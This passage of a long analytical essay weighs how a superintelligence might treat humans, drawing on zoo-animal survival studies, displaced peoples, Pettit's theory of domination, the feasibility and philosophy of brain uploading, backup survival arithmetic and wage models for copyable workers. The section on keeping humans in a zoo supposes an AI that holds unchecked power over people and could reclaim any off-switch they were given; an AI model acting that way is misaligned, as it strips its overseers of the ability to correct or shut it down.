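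Asian elephants born in zoos died sooner as adults than elephants captured in the wild and imported at a median age of about three and a half. Clubb and colleagues concluded that the harm probably began in the womb or in early infancy. Moving an Asian elephant to another zoo also raised its risk of death for about four years. The researchers name stress and obesity as likely causes. Survival of adult African elephants in zoos was improving, but in 2005 their risk of dying was still 2.8 times that of females in Amboseli, counting only natural deaths there.

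In 2003 Ros Clubb and Georgia Mason used studies of 35 carnivore species and found that the farther a species ranges in the wild, the more it paces in captivity and the more of its young die there. Polar bears, among the worst affected, spent about a quarter of the day pacing and lost 65% of their infants. Scientific American reported that a typical polar bear enclosure is a millionth the size of the animal's smallest home range. *Stereotypic route-tracing in captive Carnivora is predicted by species-typical home range sizes* used nearly twice as much data on repetitive behaviour as the original study and again found that range predicted pacing.

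Captive carnivores that range widely in the wild may need new places to go more than they need a bigger enclosure. *The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora reflect naturally itinerant lifestyles* (Bandeli, Mellor and Kroshko, 2023) tested eight traits that go with a large home range, including energy needs, movement and contact with other animals, and traced the welfare problems to an itinerant way of life. Its data on early deaths alone covered 13,518 captive animals. Humans are harder to classify, because our species reached Patagonia on foot from Africa, yet many people have lived contentedly within a day's walk of their birthplace.

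In the broadest comparison of survival, *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits*, Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues (2016) compared wild and zoo populations of 59 mammal species. They found that 84% of the species, including every carnivore in the sample, lived longer in zoos. They measured longevity as the age by which 90% of the animals that reached their first birthday had died.

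Small, fast-breeding mammals gained the most from living in zoos, because predators, hunger and disease kill so many of them in the wild. Long-lived, slow-breeding mammals with low death rates in the wild gained less, and some did slightly worse in zoos. Humans are among the longest-lived and slowest-breeding mammals. But the study could only use generations in which every animal had died, so its results for long-lived species reflect zoos as they were decades ago.

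Zoos have improved much since then, at least for some species. In *Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions mirror historical advances* (2023), Tidière, Colchero and colleagues examined records of 8,864 seals, sea lions, polar bears and dolphins, going back to 1829. The share of animals that died in their first year fell from 22–51% before 1990 to 8–26% after 2005. Life expectancy in zoos is now 1.65 to 3.55 times that of wild animals of the same species. Polar bears, which looked worst in 2003, have improved too. Many of the researchers work for zoos, but the comparison uses a large database and published survival data from the wild.

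Zoo animals can live longer than wild ones without being healthier. Cristofari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins*, found that male king penguins lived to a median age of 20.7 years in zoos and 13.5 in the wild. They also estimated biological age from chemical marks on the DNA of 64 living males. By this estimate, the zoo birds were 2.6 to 6.5 years older than wild birds of the same calendar age, a gap similar to that between human smokers and non-smokers. Zoo life made the birds sedentary and well fed, and also protected them from dangers that would have killed frail birds at sea.

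Cristofari and colleagues compare this to the modern Western way of life, in which people also live longer and exercise less. People in rich countries have thus moved some way toward zoo conditions, and most would refuse to go back to the wild. A superintelligence could presumably extend their lives much further. The animal evidence gives little reason to fear that its captives would die young. But some zoo carnivores pace even though they outlive their wild relatives, which shows that a keeper can help an animal survive and still fail to provide something it needs.

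### People who lived beside a stronger society

In some historical cases, the weaker party was human. Farmers from around the Aegean began spreading across Europe about 8,500 years ago, into land where foragers lived. The geneticist Selina Brace and colleagues (2019) studied DNA from 6 people who lived in Britain before farming and 67 who lived there afterwards. They found that continental farmers brought agriculture to Britain, and that the local foragers contributed little to the ancestry of later Britons. DNA doesn't show how much of this was due to violence, disease or the farmers' larger numbers.

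Farmers didn't always displace foragers quickly. Ruth Bollongino and colleagues (2013) studied bones from the Blätterhöhle, a cave in western Germany. They identified descendants of the earlier foragers who still lived largely on freshwater fish some 2,000 years after farmers had settled in central Europe. The two groups had shared a region for about eighty generations. Nobody had decided to preserve the foragers, and their way of life eventually disappeared.

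In the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, the United States promised the Lakota of the Great Plains a large reservation, including the Black Hills, for their "absolute and undisturbed use". An army expedition found gold there in 1874. Congress threatened to stop the Lakota's rations unless they gave up the hills, and took the hills in 1877. Hunters soon killed almost all the remaining bison, leaving the Lakota dependent on government food, and in the 1880s federal officials banned their Sun Dance. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the Lakota were owed compensation for the hills. They have refused the money, which has since grown to well over a billion dollars, because they want the land.

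The economists Donna Feir, Rob Gillezeau and Maggie Jones measured how the loss of the bison affected the peoples who relied on it. These peoples had been among the tallest in the world, but their height advantage disappeared among those born after the slaughter. Their communities' incomes are still about 25% lower, on average, than those of other Native American nations. The lasting damage came from losing a way of life as well as territory.

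In 1831 Chief Justice John Marshall likened Native nations' relation to the United States to that of "a ward to his guardian", and American law continued to use the comparison. But the United States' own courts judged how it treated these nations, and in 1903 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could break a treaty with a Native nation on its own authority. An AI that promised people a reserve and also interpreted the promise would be in a similar position to the United States.

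The Sentinelese, who live on North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, are the closest example of Musk's reserve at its best. India forbids outsiders to land. Most estimates of the population run from a few dozen to a few hundred. In 1880 a British official, Maurice Vidal Portman, carried off two adults and four children. The adults soon died, and Portman sent the children back with presents. Indian expeditions left gifts on the beaches for decades, but the government largely ended the expeditions in the 1990s. When the islanders killed an American missionary in 2018, India didn't punish them.

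Isolation has almost certainly helped them survive. The Great Andamanese, who lived on nearby islands, numbered several thousand when the British settled there in 1858, and disease and colonization reduced them to a few dozen. But the islanders also go without antibiotics and surgery, and nobody can ask whether they want them without ending the isolation. A superintelligence that left humans just as isolated might also leave them with diseases it could cure.

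Farms in the United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s, and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and cars took over their work. Owners sent many to slaughter, but they also stopped replacing animals that died. The country now has 6 to 7 million horses, most of them kept for riding, sport or company, and many seem to lead easier lives than plough horses did. By controlling breeding, a keeper could reduce humanity to a small, comfortable population without harming anyone alive.

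### What would be different for humans

These cases mainly show that treatment depends on purpose. The Lakota kept the Black Hills until gold made the land valuable, while the Sentinelese have kept their island, which has little that India wants. Horse populations fell when their labor was no longer needed, then partly recovered as people kept horses for companionship. A human zoo for research would probably treat people differently from one for conservation, even if the enclosures were identical. An AI that needs humans for something would not necessarily be safer for them than one that merely likes them.

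The comparison with farmers and settlers is weaker on competition, because they were the same species as the people they displaced, ate similar food and wanted the same land. A superintelligence might want the land too, but it wouldn't need the food, and it would have more places to go than human settlers did. The diseases that killed so many Native Americans and Andamanese came from contact with other humans. An AI would carry no such infections, and it could prevent epidemics among its captives.

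A superintelligence would also understand humans much better than zookeepers understand elephants. Zoos needed decades to discover that moving elephants was dangerous, or how to keep young seals alive. Humans, unlike elephants, could explain what was wrong, and a superintelligence might know before they told it. It could give each person projects, travel and company to suit them, so none of the failures in the animal studies need recur. Whether it did so would still depend on the zoo's purpose. Poultry companies, for example, know a great deal about chickens and have used much of that knowledge to make them grow faster.

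Unlike zoo animals, humans can know that someone is keeping them and resent it. An elephant suffers from a small enclosure or a missing companion, but a person could have everything she wanted and still be miserable because another being had decided what she could have. The humans in Tegmark's scenario lament their fate for this sort of reason.

The resentment might fade. Most people today have almost no influence over the direction of civilization, and few of them are upset about it day to day. Children born in the zoo would have no other life to miss. But the keeper could also disguise the walls or drug the residents, and their reported happiness would then be little evidence that they were living well.

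### Is a kind keeper still a master?

The philosopher Philip Pettit's work implies that humans kept like zoo animals would be unfree even if the enclosure were excellent, the keeper were honest and nobody resented it. In *Republicanism* (1997), he considers a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave does whatever he likes, but only because the master permits it, and the master could change his mind at any time without answering to anyone. Pettit concludes that the slave is unfree, because he understands freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has unchecked power over you, even power they use kindly.

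Pettit supports this in *On the People's Terms* (2012) by extending an argument of Isaiah Berlin's. Thomas Hobbes had held that you are free if nobody stops you from doing what you want. Berlin objected that a prisoner could then become free just by losing the wish to leave, which is absurd. He compared a person's options to doors and argued that all of them must be open, including those you don't want to use. Pettit adds that if a prisoner can't free himself by giving up the wish to leave, he can't free himself by charming the guard into opening the doors either. He is free only if no guard can shut them at will.

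The last step is disputed. A prisoner who charms the guard can actually walk out, unlike one who has only stopped wanting to leave. The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that a power to interfere reduces freedom only to the extent that its holder is likely to use it. If a superintelligence were so reliably kind that it had a one-in-a-billion chance of interfering, they would consider its subjects almost completely free. Pettit would call those subjects dominated, because their freedom would depend on its goodwill.

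Some of what makes a human master objectionable might not apply to a superintelligence. People in someone's power often flatter him, watch his moods and censor themselves. Pettit's test of freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. A superintelligence that couldn't be flattered and took no offence would give people less reason to grovel. They would still have to ask it for anything it controlled, and would have no recourse if it refused.

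Pettit argues that nature can limit what people are able to do, but only an agent can dominate them, because only an agent can impose its will. This answers the common reply that people have always depended on things they don't control, such as the weather, without being slaves to them. A zookeeper is an agent, so the comparison with weather fails unless the AI is more like an automatic system with no will of its own. People might well find it easier to live under such a system, though they could be just as helpless.

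States are the harder comparison, because they are agents and can imprison or kill their subjects. Pettit answers that a state needn't dominate citizens who share control over it through elections, courts and the right to protest. When a decision goes against them, they can blame bad luck rather than a master's will. Real states often fall short of this standard. Thomas Simpson (2017) argues that no state can meet it, because a large enough group of citizens could always join together and take away another citizen's rights.

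Simpson's objection shows that non-domination can't be all or nothing. But a state still dominates people much less than a superintelligent zookeeper would. A government needs soldiers, clerks and taxpayers to carry out its orders, and they sometimes refuse. A superintelligence with its own robots would need no human cooperation, and no coalition of humans could outvote or overthrow it.

The Sentinelese are a difficult case for Pettit's view. India could withdraw its protection without giving any islander a say, so on his view they seem to be dominated and therefore unfree. Yet it is odd to call them unfree when they have governed themselves for as long as anyone knows and may never have heard of India. The theory does identify a real danger to them, whether or not that danger makes them less free today.

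In the zoo scenario, that danger may be reason enough to want a check on the AI, even for someone who accepts Carter and Kramer's view. The AI's purposes could change over centuries, and the humans it keeps might be unable to tell in advance. It could promise them a way out, or give some of them the power to switch it off. But an AI able to run the zoo could probably take that power back, unless people had secured it before the AI became that capable.

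## Can a person be uploaded, and would it still be that person?

Humans in a zoo would still need food, air and space. Uploads would need only computers and electricity, which is why Greenblatt suspects that an AI willing to spend very little on people might upload them. Some people would volunteer. Anyone considering it would want to know whether the copying works, whether the copy would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person. Better technology might never settle the last two questions.

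### What uploading would involve

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation of a brain from a simulation. A simulation only has to produce the right outputs, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes as the original brain, at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might write like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. An upload has to be an emulation. A superintelligence could probably build imitations good enough to fool a person's family, so they couldn't tell an imitation from an emulation by talking to it.

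Every current method of seeing all the connections between brain cells destroys the brain, so uploading a person would begin with their death. Technicians first pump a fixative through the blood vessels to lock proteins in place. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation gave a prize to a company that had fixed a whole pig brain and cooled it to −135 °C, with its connections still visible under an electron microscope. A brain should last for centuries at that temperature, but nobody knows whether this method preserves everything that memory depends on.

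Next, researchers cut the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one. The neuroscientist Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images of the fruit fly brain, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Correcting the first map of a whole adult fly brain took 33 person-years.

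That map stopped at the neck, but Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* presents the first finished map of a male fly's entire nervous system, including the nerve cord, through which the brain moves the body. The new map covers 166,700 neurons and took ten years to make, with 44 person-years of work spent on correction, according to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026).

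Nobody has come close to mapping a mammal's whole brain. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, the junctions where neurons signal to each other. That is nearly as many neurons as a fly has, but only 0.2% of the mouse's brain. The largest human sample is about the same size, less than a millionth of a human brain. Its first release included only 104 neurons that people had fully checked.

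A complete map would still not be enough to run the brain. A connectome gives the number of synapses between any two neurons. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) lists what it leaves out, including how strongly each synapse acts, how long its signal takes and the electrical properties of each cell.

In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues modeled the fly's brain without most of this detail. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and multiplied every synapse count by one constant, which they tuned until sugar-sensing neurons set off the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. The model still got 91% of 164 predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, right. Such shortcuts suit flies because one fly's wiring closely resembles another's and fixes much of what the fly does. Learning has a much larger role in the mammalian cortex, so what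 makes one person different from another probably lies largely in details that the fly model left out.

### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video in which a model of a fly's brain controls a simulated fly's body. The Transmitter reported that the company announced it had "uploaded" a fly. But Eon's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), calls the fly "very much a work-in-progress".

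Two weeks later the biologist Bing Wen Brunton replied with a "digital sphinx". Her team connected a model of the nervous system of a roundworm, which has no legs and only 302 neurons, to a simulated fly's body and trained the model to move it. If a worm's wiring can be trained to move a fly's body, lifelike movement is weak evidence that a model has captured how a fly's brain controls movement.

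Hobbyists joined in that September. Evan Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, used GPT-6 Astra to put the new male connectome into the video game Minecraft in two days. Someone else posted a fly playing the rhythm game Beat Saber, but said it had trained on only one track and couldn't play others. Mineault looked into several of these projects and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly.

*The Fly in the Machine* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) points out that Eon's fly also can't form memories, because the model has no rules for changing its connections. A person copied this way would never be able to form new memories.

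The table shows how far researchers have got with the five animals that Zanichelli and colleagues review.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Neurons recorded at once | Running models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Complete, for about ten worms | About half | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | 139,000 in the brain, 166,700 with the nerve cord | Complete | Tens of thousands | Whole brain, with guessed cell properties |
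| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, correction under way | About 80%, too slowly to catch every signal | Single circuits |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | About a million | Patches of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than a millionth of the brain | Hundreds at most | Human-sized networks with mostly estimated wiring |

### What could a superintelligence speed up?

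A fly's brain has about 139,000 neurons and a human's has about 86 billion, or about 620,000 times as many. Correcting a map of a human brain would take about 20 million person-years at the pace of the first fly map. The whole map would cost $8.6 trillion at $100 a neuron, the estimated price in recent zebrafish work.

Mapping a human brain would take more work than its neuron count suggests, because human neurons are larger than a fly's and have more connections. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, images of a fly's brain would fill about 80 terabytes, while images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, roughly 30 million times as much.

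Much of the difficulty is a shortage of labour, which a superintelligence could relieve. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people now work directly on brain emulation. Better microscopes and AI tracing have already lowered the cost of mapping a neuron, which was about $16,500 for the roundworm. At one cent per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost less than a billion dollars.

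Scanning would also need a lot of equipment. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that 40 to 50 of the newest electron microscopes could image a mouse brain in five years. A human brain has more than 2,000 times the volume, so imaging one in the same time would take around 100,000 microscopes. That many would be very hard for a university to obtain, but perhaps not for a superintelligence with its own factories.

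Computing power may be less of a problem. If a human neuron needs about as much computation as Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for a mouse neuron, a whole human brain needs roughly 30 to 340 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second). The largest supercomputers passed 1,000 petaflops in 2022, though moving data between so many chips is harder than doing the calculations. A Japanese team's simulation of a network the size of the human cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons, ran 578 times slower than real time. The petaflop estimate also depends on simple models of neurons being good enough. An emulation that had to track the chemistry inside each cell would need far more computing power.

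Other obstacles are physical. Light scatters in living tissue, so microscopes can follow individual cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues see no realistic prospect of recording every neuron in a living mammal. Researchers can scan a dead brain for as long as they need, but the scan can't record how its cells behaved in life. An uploader would have to work that out from the cells' shapes and molecules, which nobody can yet do reliably.

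A superintelligence might learn how to upload a person by studying flies and fish, since researchers can map their brains and also record much of their brain activity while the animals are alive. Some of the experiments would still take time, because a superintelligence can't speed up how a mouse learns. If preserving or scanning a brain loses something that a memory depends on, even a superintelligence could not recover it.

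### Is the copy the same person?

Suppose Ana goes to a clinic where a machine destroys her brain while scanning it, and a computer then runs a perfect emulation of it. The upload remembers her childhood, loves her husband and believes it is Ana. If it is right, she has survived and never has to grow old, but if it is wrong, the clinic has killed her and made a replacement.

Now suppose that the scanner leaves her brain unharmed. Ana gets up from the table while the upload wakes in the computer. They can't be the same person, since Ana could be asleep while the upload was in pain. Most people would say that the woman who got up is Ana and the upload is somebody else. But the upload would be exactly the same if the scan had destroyed her brain, and it is hard to see how her death could turn it into her. The philosopher David Chalmers considers this a serious reason to doubt that anyone survives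 a destructive scan.

Some philosophers hold that the copy is always someone else. Eric Olson argues that a person is a living animal, and scanning an animal's brain doesn't move the animal into the computer. Patrick Hopkins, himself a transhumanist, thinks uploading won't work, according to The New Atlantis. He argues that people who talk of "transferring" a mind are treating it like a soul that can leave one body for another, when the machine only makes a copy.

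In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argues that this dispute is about the wrong thing, because what matters in survival is psychological continuity rather than identity. By psychological continuity he means the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that link a person to her later self. He imagines that surgeons put the two halves of a patient's brain into two new bodies, and that both people wake with the patient's memories and character. If only one transplant had worked, we would say that the patient had survived, and it would be odd if a second success were as bad as death. Yet the patient can't be identical to two different people, so Parfit concludes that she can keep what matters in survival without being identical to either of them.

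Parfit also thought this continuity could have any cause, including a scanner. On his view, once Ana knows what the upload will remember and want, there is nothing more to find out about whether it is "really" her. A destructive scan would be about as good for her as ordinary survival.

The transplant case supports Parfit less than it seems to, because each of the two new people has half of the patient's original brain, whereas the upload has none of Ana's. Someone who thinks that a person continues only if enough of her brain does can accept everything he says about the transplant and still refuse the scan. Parfit answers that an artificial eye that sees as well as a natural one is just as good, so an artificial cause of memory should be too. That will persuade people who value the memories for themselves, but not those who value them as signs that Ana is still there.

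Chalmers describes a procedure that keeps the brain working throughout. Surgeons replace 1% of Ana's brain each month with circuits that do exactly what the old cells did, while she goes on talking and working. Replacing 1% of a brain surely doesn't turn someone into another person. If each operation leaves her the same person, she is still Ana after a hundred months, when her brain has no living cells left. If she survives replacement over a hundred months, she might also survive it over a hundred days or a hundred minutes, and a fast enough replacement is hard to tell from a destructive scan.

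One objection to gradual replacement is that small changes add up. Removing one grain from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough of them does. However, a heap visibly shrinks, while Ana's memories and behaviour stay the same throughout. Chalmers is reasonably confident that she would survive gradual replacement, and less sure about a sudden scan.

Gradual replacement is therefore the most reassuring way to upload, but also the hardest. Each circuit would have to match a particular living cell, and it is difficult to record cells deep inside a living brain. Surgeons would probably need machines small enough to sit beside every neuron.

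### Would an upload be conscious?

An upload might have all of Ana's memories and feel nothing, or it might be fully conscious but a new person. Deciding whether it is Ana therefore doesn't settle whether it is conscious.

The best-known argument that an upload would have no mind is John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980. Searle imagines sitting in a room with an enormous rule book. People pass in questions written in Chinese, which he can't read, and he follows the rules to put together symbols that turn out to be excellent answers. He understands no Chinese, and he argues that a computer running a program doesn't understand anything either. A common reply is that the whole system might understand Chinese even though Searle, who is only one part of it, doesn't.

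Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, illustrates Searle's side of the dispute with a computer model of a volcano, which never erupts. A simulated calculator, however, does add. The dispute is over whether simulating consciousness would produce it, as with addition, or only model it, as with an eruption.

Chalmers uses gradual replacement again to argue that experience is like addition. If circuits can't support experience, then Ana's must either vanish suddenly or fade during those hundred months. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one tiny part of her brain would end a full inner life. If it faded, she would sincerely describe a sunset as vivid while experiencing almost nothing, even though her reasoning was sound. Chalmers finds both possibilities so implausible that he concludes her experience would stay.

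Agar thinks Ana's consciousness could well fade. People with Alzheimer's disease often notice a loss only when they fail at something they used to do. Ana's implants would do everything her neurons once did, so she would have no such failures and might never notice the loss. The comparison isn't perfect, because Alzheimer's can damage people's ability to monitor themselves, and Ana's would work normally. Agar also suggests that consciousness may have a speed limit. Catching a ball and keeping one's balance involve fast processing that people aren't aware of, so an upload that ran a million times faster than a brain might think too quickly to be aware of anything.

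A different objection comes from integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. According to the theory, consciousness depends on a machine's physical organization and not on the program it runs. If it is correct, an ordinary digital computer would have almost no experience even while running a perfect emulation of a brain, though a computer with circuits laid out like a brain might have plenty. Many neuroscientists reject the theory, but no rival has general support.

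Asking the upload wouldn't help. An exact emulation of someone who says she is conscious will also say that she is conscious.

### Agar's wager

Agar uses this uncertainty to argue that nobody should upload. He models the argument on Blaise Pascal's wager, which says that it is prudent to believe in God even if you doubt he exists. Agar's version is a bet between Searle and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects uploads to think and feel. It has five premises:

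1. If Kurzweil is right, a person who uploads survives, free of disease and with a far more powerful mind. If Searle is right, she dies and an unconscious machine replaces her.
2. Nobody can rule out that Searle is right. Even someone fairly sure of Kurzweil's view might give it 80% and Searle's 20%.
3. She has a lot to lose. Medicine will probably halt ageing before anyone can upload, so she will be healthy and have centuries ahead of her.
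4. She has less to gain than it seems, because enhancements that leave her brain alive will already satisfy most of her wishes.
5. No test will settle the matter before she has to choose.

Agar supports the fourth premise by comparing two lotteries. Most people prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although the average winnings are the same, because the first million buys most of what they want. He thinks extra intelligence also brings diminishing benefits. It might even be unwelcome, since a parent who became vastly more intelligent might stop caring about her children.

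Neil Levy, in *Searle's wager*, objects that a rule against doing anything that might kill you can't guide anyone, because too many actions carry some risk of death. He also thinks uploading is less likely to mean death than Agar supposes. His first objection defeats the simplest form of the wager, in which any chance of death is reason enough not to upload. It is weaker against a version that compares what a person stands to gain and lose by uploading. John Danaher, in *Should we Upload Our Minds?* (2011), identifies the premise about expected payoffs as the crucial one.

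The payoffs are easy to compare. Let B be the value of her life if she keeps her brain, U its value if uploading succeeds, and zero the value of being dead. With an 80% chance of success, she should upload if

0.8 × U > B, or U > 1.25 × B

So even a 20% risk of death would be worth taking if life as an upload were more than 25% better. Agar has to show that it wouldn't be that much better, but his lottery shows only that a second million dollars is worth less than the first. A second thousand years of life might be worth just as much as the first thousand.

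But the wager also leaves out whether the upload would be the same person. Suppose Ana gives an 80% chance that the upload would be conscious and, if it is, a 70% chance that it would be her. Her chance of surviving is then 56%, so uploading would have to make her life almost 80% better to justify the risk. Agar himself accepts that someone with a terminal illness might reasonably take it.

His argument works better as a reason to wait. Someone who doesn't age and has a 1-in-1,000 risk of dying each year gives up very little by spending another decade watching what happens to other people, while a failed upload can't be undone. This assumes that nobody forces her to choose sooner and that she will learn something by waiting. If no evidence could ever show whether uploads are conscious, waiting longer wouldn't help her decide.

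### How long would an upload live?

An uploaded mind could still be lost, although people often describe uploading as immortality. If the risk of loss is the same every year, h, the mind's expected life is 1/h years. A mind on a single computer with a 1% yearly risk would last 100 years on average, which is not much longer than people live already.

Backups improve on this enormously. Suppose Ana has three copies in different places, each with an independent 1% chance of being lost each year, and someone replaces any lost copy by the end of the year. The probability of losing all three in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, so she can expect to last about a million years. If nobody replaced lost copies, the last of the three would survive only about 183 years on average.

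The risks also have to be independent. Suppose there is a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of something that destroys every copy at once, such as a war, a software fault or a decision by the AI that owns the computers. The total yearly risk becomes

0.0001 + 0.000001 = 0.000101

and the expected life falls from a million years to about 9,900. Adding a fourth copy would gain her only about another hundred years.

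If Ana faces any constant risk of death, she will eventually die. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, prove that a slowly growing number of copies gives a real chance of never dying. For example, Ana could keep three copies for the first 9,000 years, four for the next 90,000, five for the next 900,000 and so on. If the risks stayed independent, her chance of losing every copy would be only about 1%. In practice, they expect the main danger to be risks that the copies share, including faults in the system that replaces lost copies. In the very long run, matter may become too unstable to store anything.

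Copies can also become corrupted without being destroyed. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, distinguishes the loss of a storage medium from the loss of accuracy in the records on it. A damaged copy of a mind might wake up as a subtly different person and be unable to tell, so someone would have to keep comparing the copies.

All of these figures assume that a restored backup is Ana. If it is someone else, Ana lives about 100 years however many copies she stores. Even on Parfit's view, she loses a month if she is restored from last month's copy. Copies that run instead of sitting in storage soon become separate people who need their own livelihoods.

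### What if bodies stopped ageing?

People could also live very long lives without uploading. An adult's risk of death roughly doubles every eight years, which limits human lives to about a century. A 30-year-old in a rich country has a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000. If medicine could hold the risk there, people would live about 1,000 years on average. Holding it at a ten-year-old's level, nearer 1 in 10,000, would raise the average to about 10,000 years, the same as for the upload with three backups and a shared risk. Uploading would offer a longer life only if the people or machines running the computers could get the shared risk well below 1 in 10,000 a year.

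Medicine could end ageing gradually. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey calls the point at which new treatments add more than a year to people's lives for every year that passes "longevity escape velocity". Anyone who reached that point in good health could live long enough to receive the next treatment. Agar expects medicine to get there before uploading becomes possible, because it needs progress against particular diseases, whereas uploading needs a complete understanding of the brain.

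It is still a distant prospect. In 2025 researchers extended the lives of mice by about 30% by combining two drugs, rapamycin and trametinib. Nobody has verifiably lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who died in France in 1997 at 122.

A superintelligence might cure diseases and also make the world safer, which could matter more than the choice between staying biological and being uploaded. If the yearly risk of death started at 1 in 1,000 and halved every century, a person who didn't age would have about a one-in-seven chance of ever dying, ignoring the physical limits that Sandberg and Armstrong describe. An upload would benefit from falling risks in the same way.

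Nobody can restore a crushed brain, so the body would still have one disadvantage. An ageless person who thought a copy would be her could store a scan in case of accidents, but no existing scanner can record a whole brain in enough detail for a copy without killing it.

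## What would people live on in an economy of machines and digital people?

Most adults live on wages, their own or a family member's. If machines can do every job for less, employers have little reason to pay people. An ageless human would still need food and housing for centuries, and an upload would need somebody to pay for the computer it ran on. They could live off property they owned, payments from a government or whatever an AI chose to give them.

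Some of the workers that replaced humans might also be people. A digital person is a mind that runs on a computer and has a human-like inner life, whether uploaded from a brain or built from scratch. Digital people would compete with humans for jobs, and they might have as good a claim as humans to what the economy produces.

### Why copying workers would lower wages

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy in which uploads, which he calls "ems", do nearly all the work. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he had already explained how copying uploads would lower wages, using the example of an uploaded contract lawyer. An investor offers to lend her the money for a computer to run a copy of her. She agrees if the copy could repay the loan and still earn enough to find life worth living. As long as lawyers earn more than that, she keeps agreeing. Each copy competes with all the other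 lawyers, so wages fall until another copy isn't worth making.

A few uploads who reason this way are enough to put many of the original lawyers out of work, even though there are now more lawyers than before. A large share of the new lawyers are copies of one woman. Copies can also borrow money to learn other trades.

Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for each type of job would fall to the cost of renting and running the computer, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two uploads to compete for the work. Suppose the computer costs $10 an hour and training a lawyer costs $2 million. If 10,000 copies each work 2,000 hours, the training cost is spread over 20 million hours and adds $0.10 an hour. If we ignore whatever it takes to get uploads to compete, the wage could fall to $10.10 an hour.

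If better hardware then cuts the running cost to $0.10 an hour, the wage falls to $0.20. If a million copies share the cost of training, the wage falls to just above $0.10. That would cover an upload's running cost, but a human working 2,000 hours a year at that rate would earn about $200, less than a fifth of the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day.

Hanson expected uploads to arrive before AI with human abilities, but AI already does expert work and nobody has uploaded even a fly. His argument still applies to any worker that can be copied, including AI software. An AI that wanted nothing for itself wouldn't need a life worth living, so only the cost of its computer would limit how low wages could go.

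Wages might rise for years before they fall. In Hanson's model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines first take the few jobs they do best, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. Wages fall only later, once machines replace many more workers. A decade of rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that the model is wrong.

The economist Pascual Restrepo expects a gentler ending. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers can do every job at some cost and that computing power grows without limit. In the simplest case, total output Y becomes

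Y = A × (Q + H)

In Restrepo's model, a worker earns what the computing power she saves would produce. He concludes that average wages would end up higher than they were before such AI existed, but would stop growing with the economy. Labour's share of income would be H / (Q + H), where Q is the economy's computing power and H is the extra computing power it would take to replace all human workers. That share would shrink toward zero as Q grew.

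Hanson and Restrepo differ because in Restrepo's model each new computer adds as much output as the last. If production also needs land, which nobody can manufacture, each new computer eventually adds less, so A falls and wages fall with it. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* describes this as highly plausible in the long run, once technical progress slows and land and energy become the main limits. Restrepo's result seems more likely to hold in the early decades than in the distant future.

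A reply to Restrepo, *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), proves that workers would keep a fixed share of income if machines could never do one essential physical task. If that task had a weight of 20% in production, workers would receive 20% of all income no matter how fast computing grew. But it is hard to name a physical task that robots designed by a superintelligence could never do at any price.

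### How could people get richer without working?

About 60% of American national income goes to workers, according to Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Suppose output rises 1,000-fold and wages fall to almost nothing, but the same people receive 1% of the new output as owners. Measured against the old economy, their income changes from 0.6 to

0.01 × 1,000 = 10

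and 10 / 0.6 is about 17. If the population stays constant, their income per head rises about 17-fold. The calculation ignores the 40% that already goes to owners, who are human too. If they are included, the human share falls from 100% to 1%, and income per head rises tenfold.

Hanson expects something like this, with humans' share of wealth falling while their total wealth rises fast. He thinks the upload economy could double every few weeks. A 1,000-fold rise takes ten doublings, so it might take less than a year, compared with more than two centuries at 3% annual growth.

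The human share of the economy could fall without anyone being robbed. If the economy and everyone's investments double each year, an owner who spends half her returns sees her wealth grow by 50% a year. After ten years she is 58 times as rich, but the economy is 1,024 times as big, so her share of it has fallen by about 94%. That share has gone to owners who spent less, some of whom may be machines.

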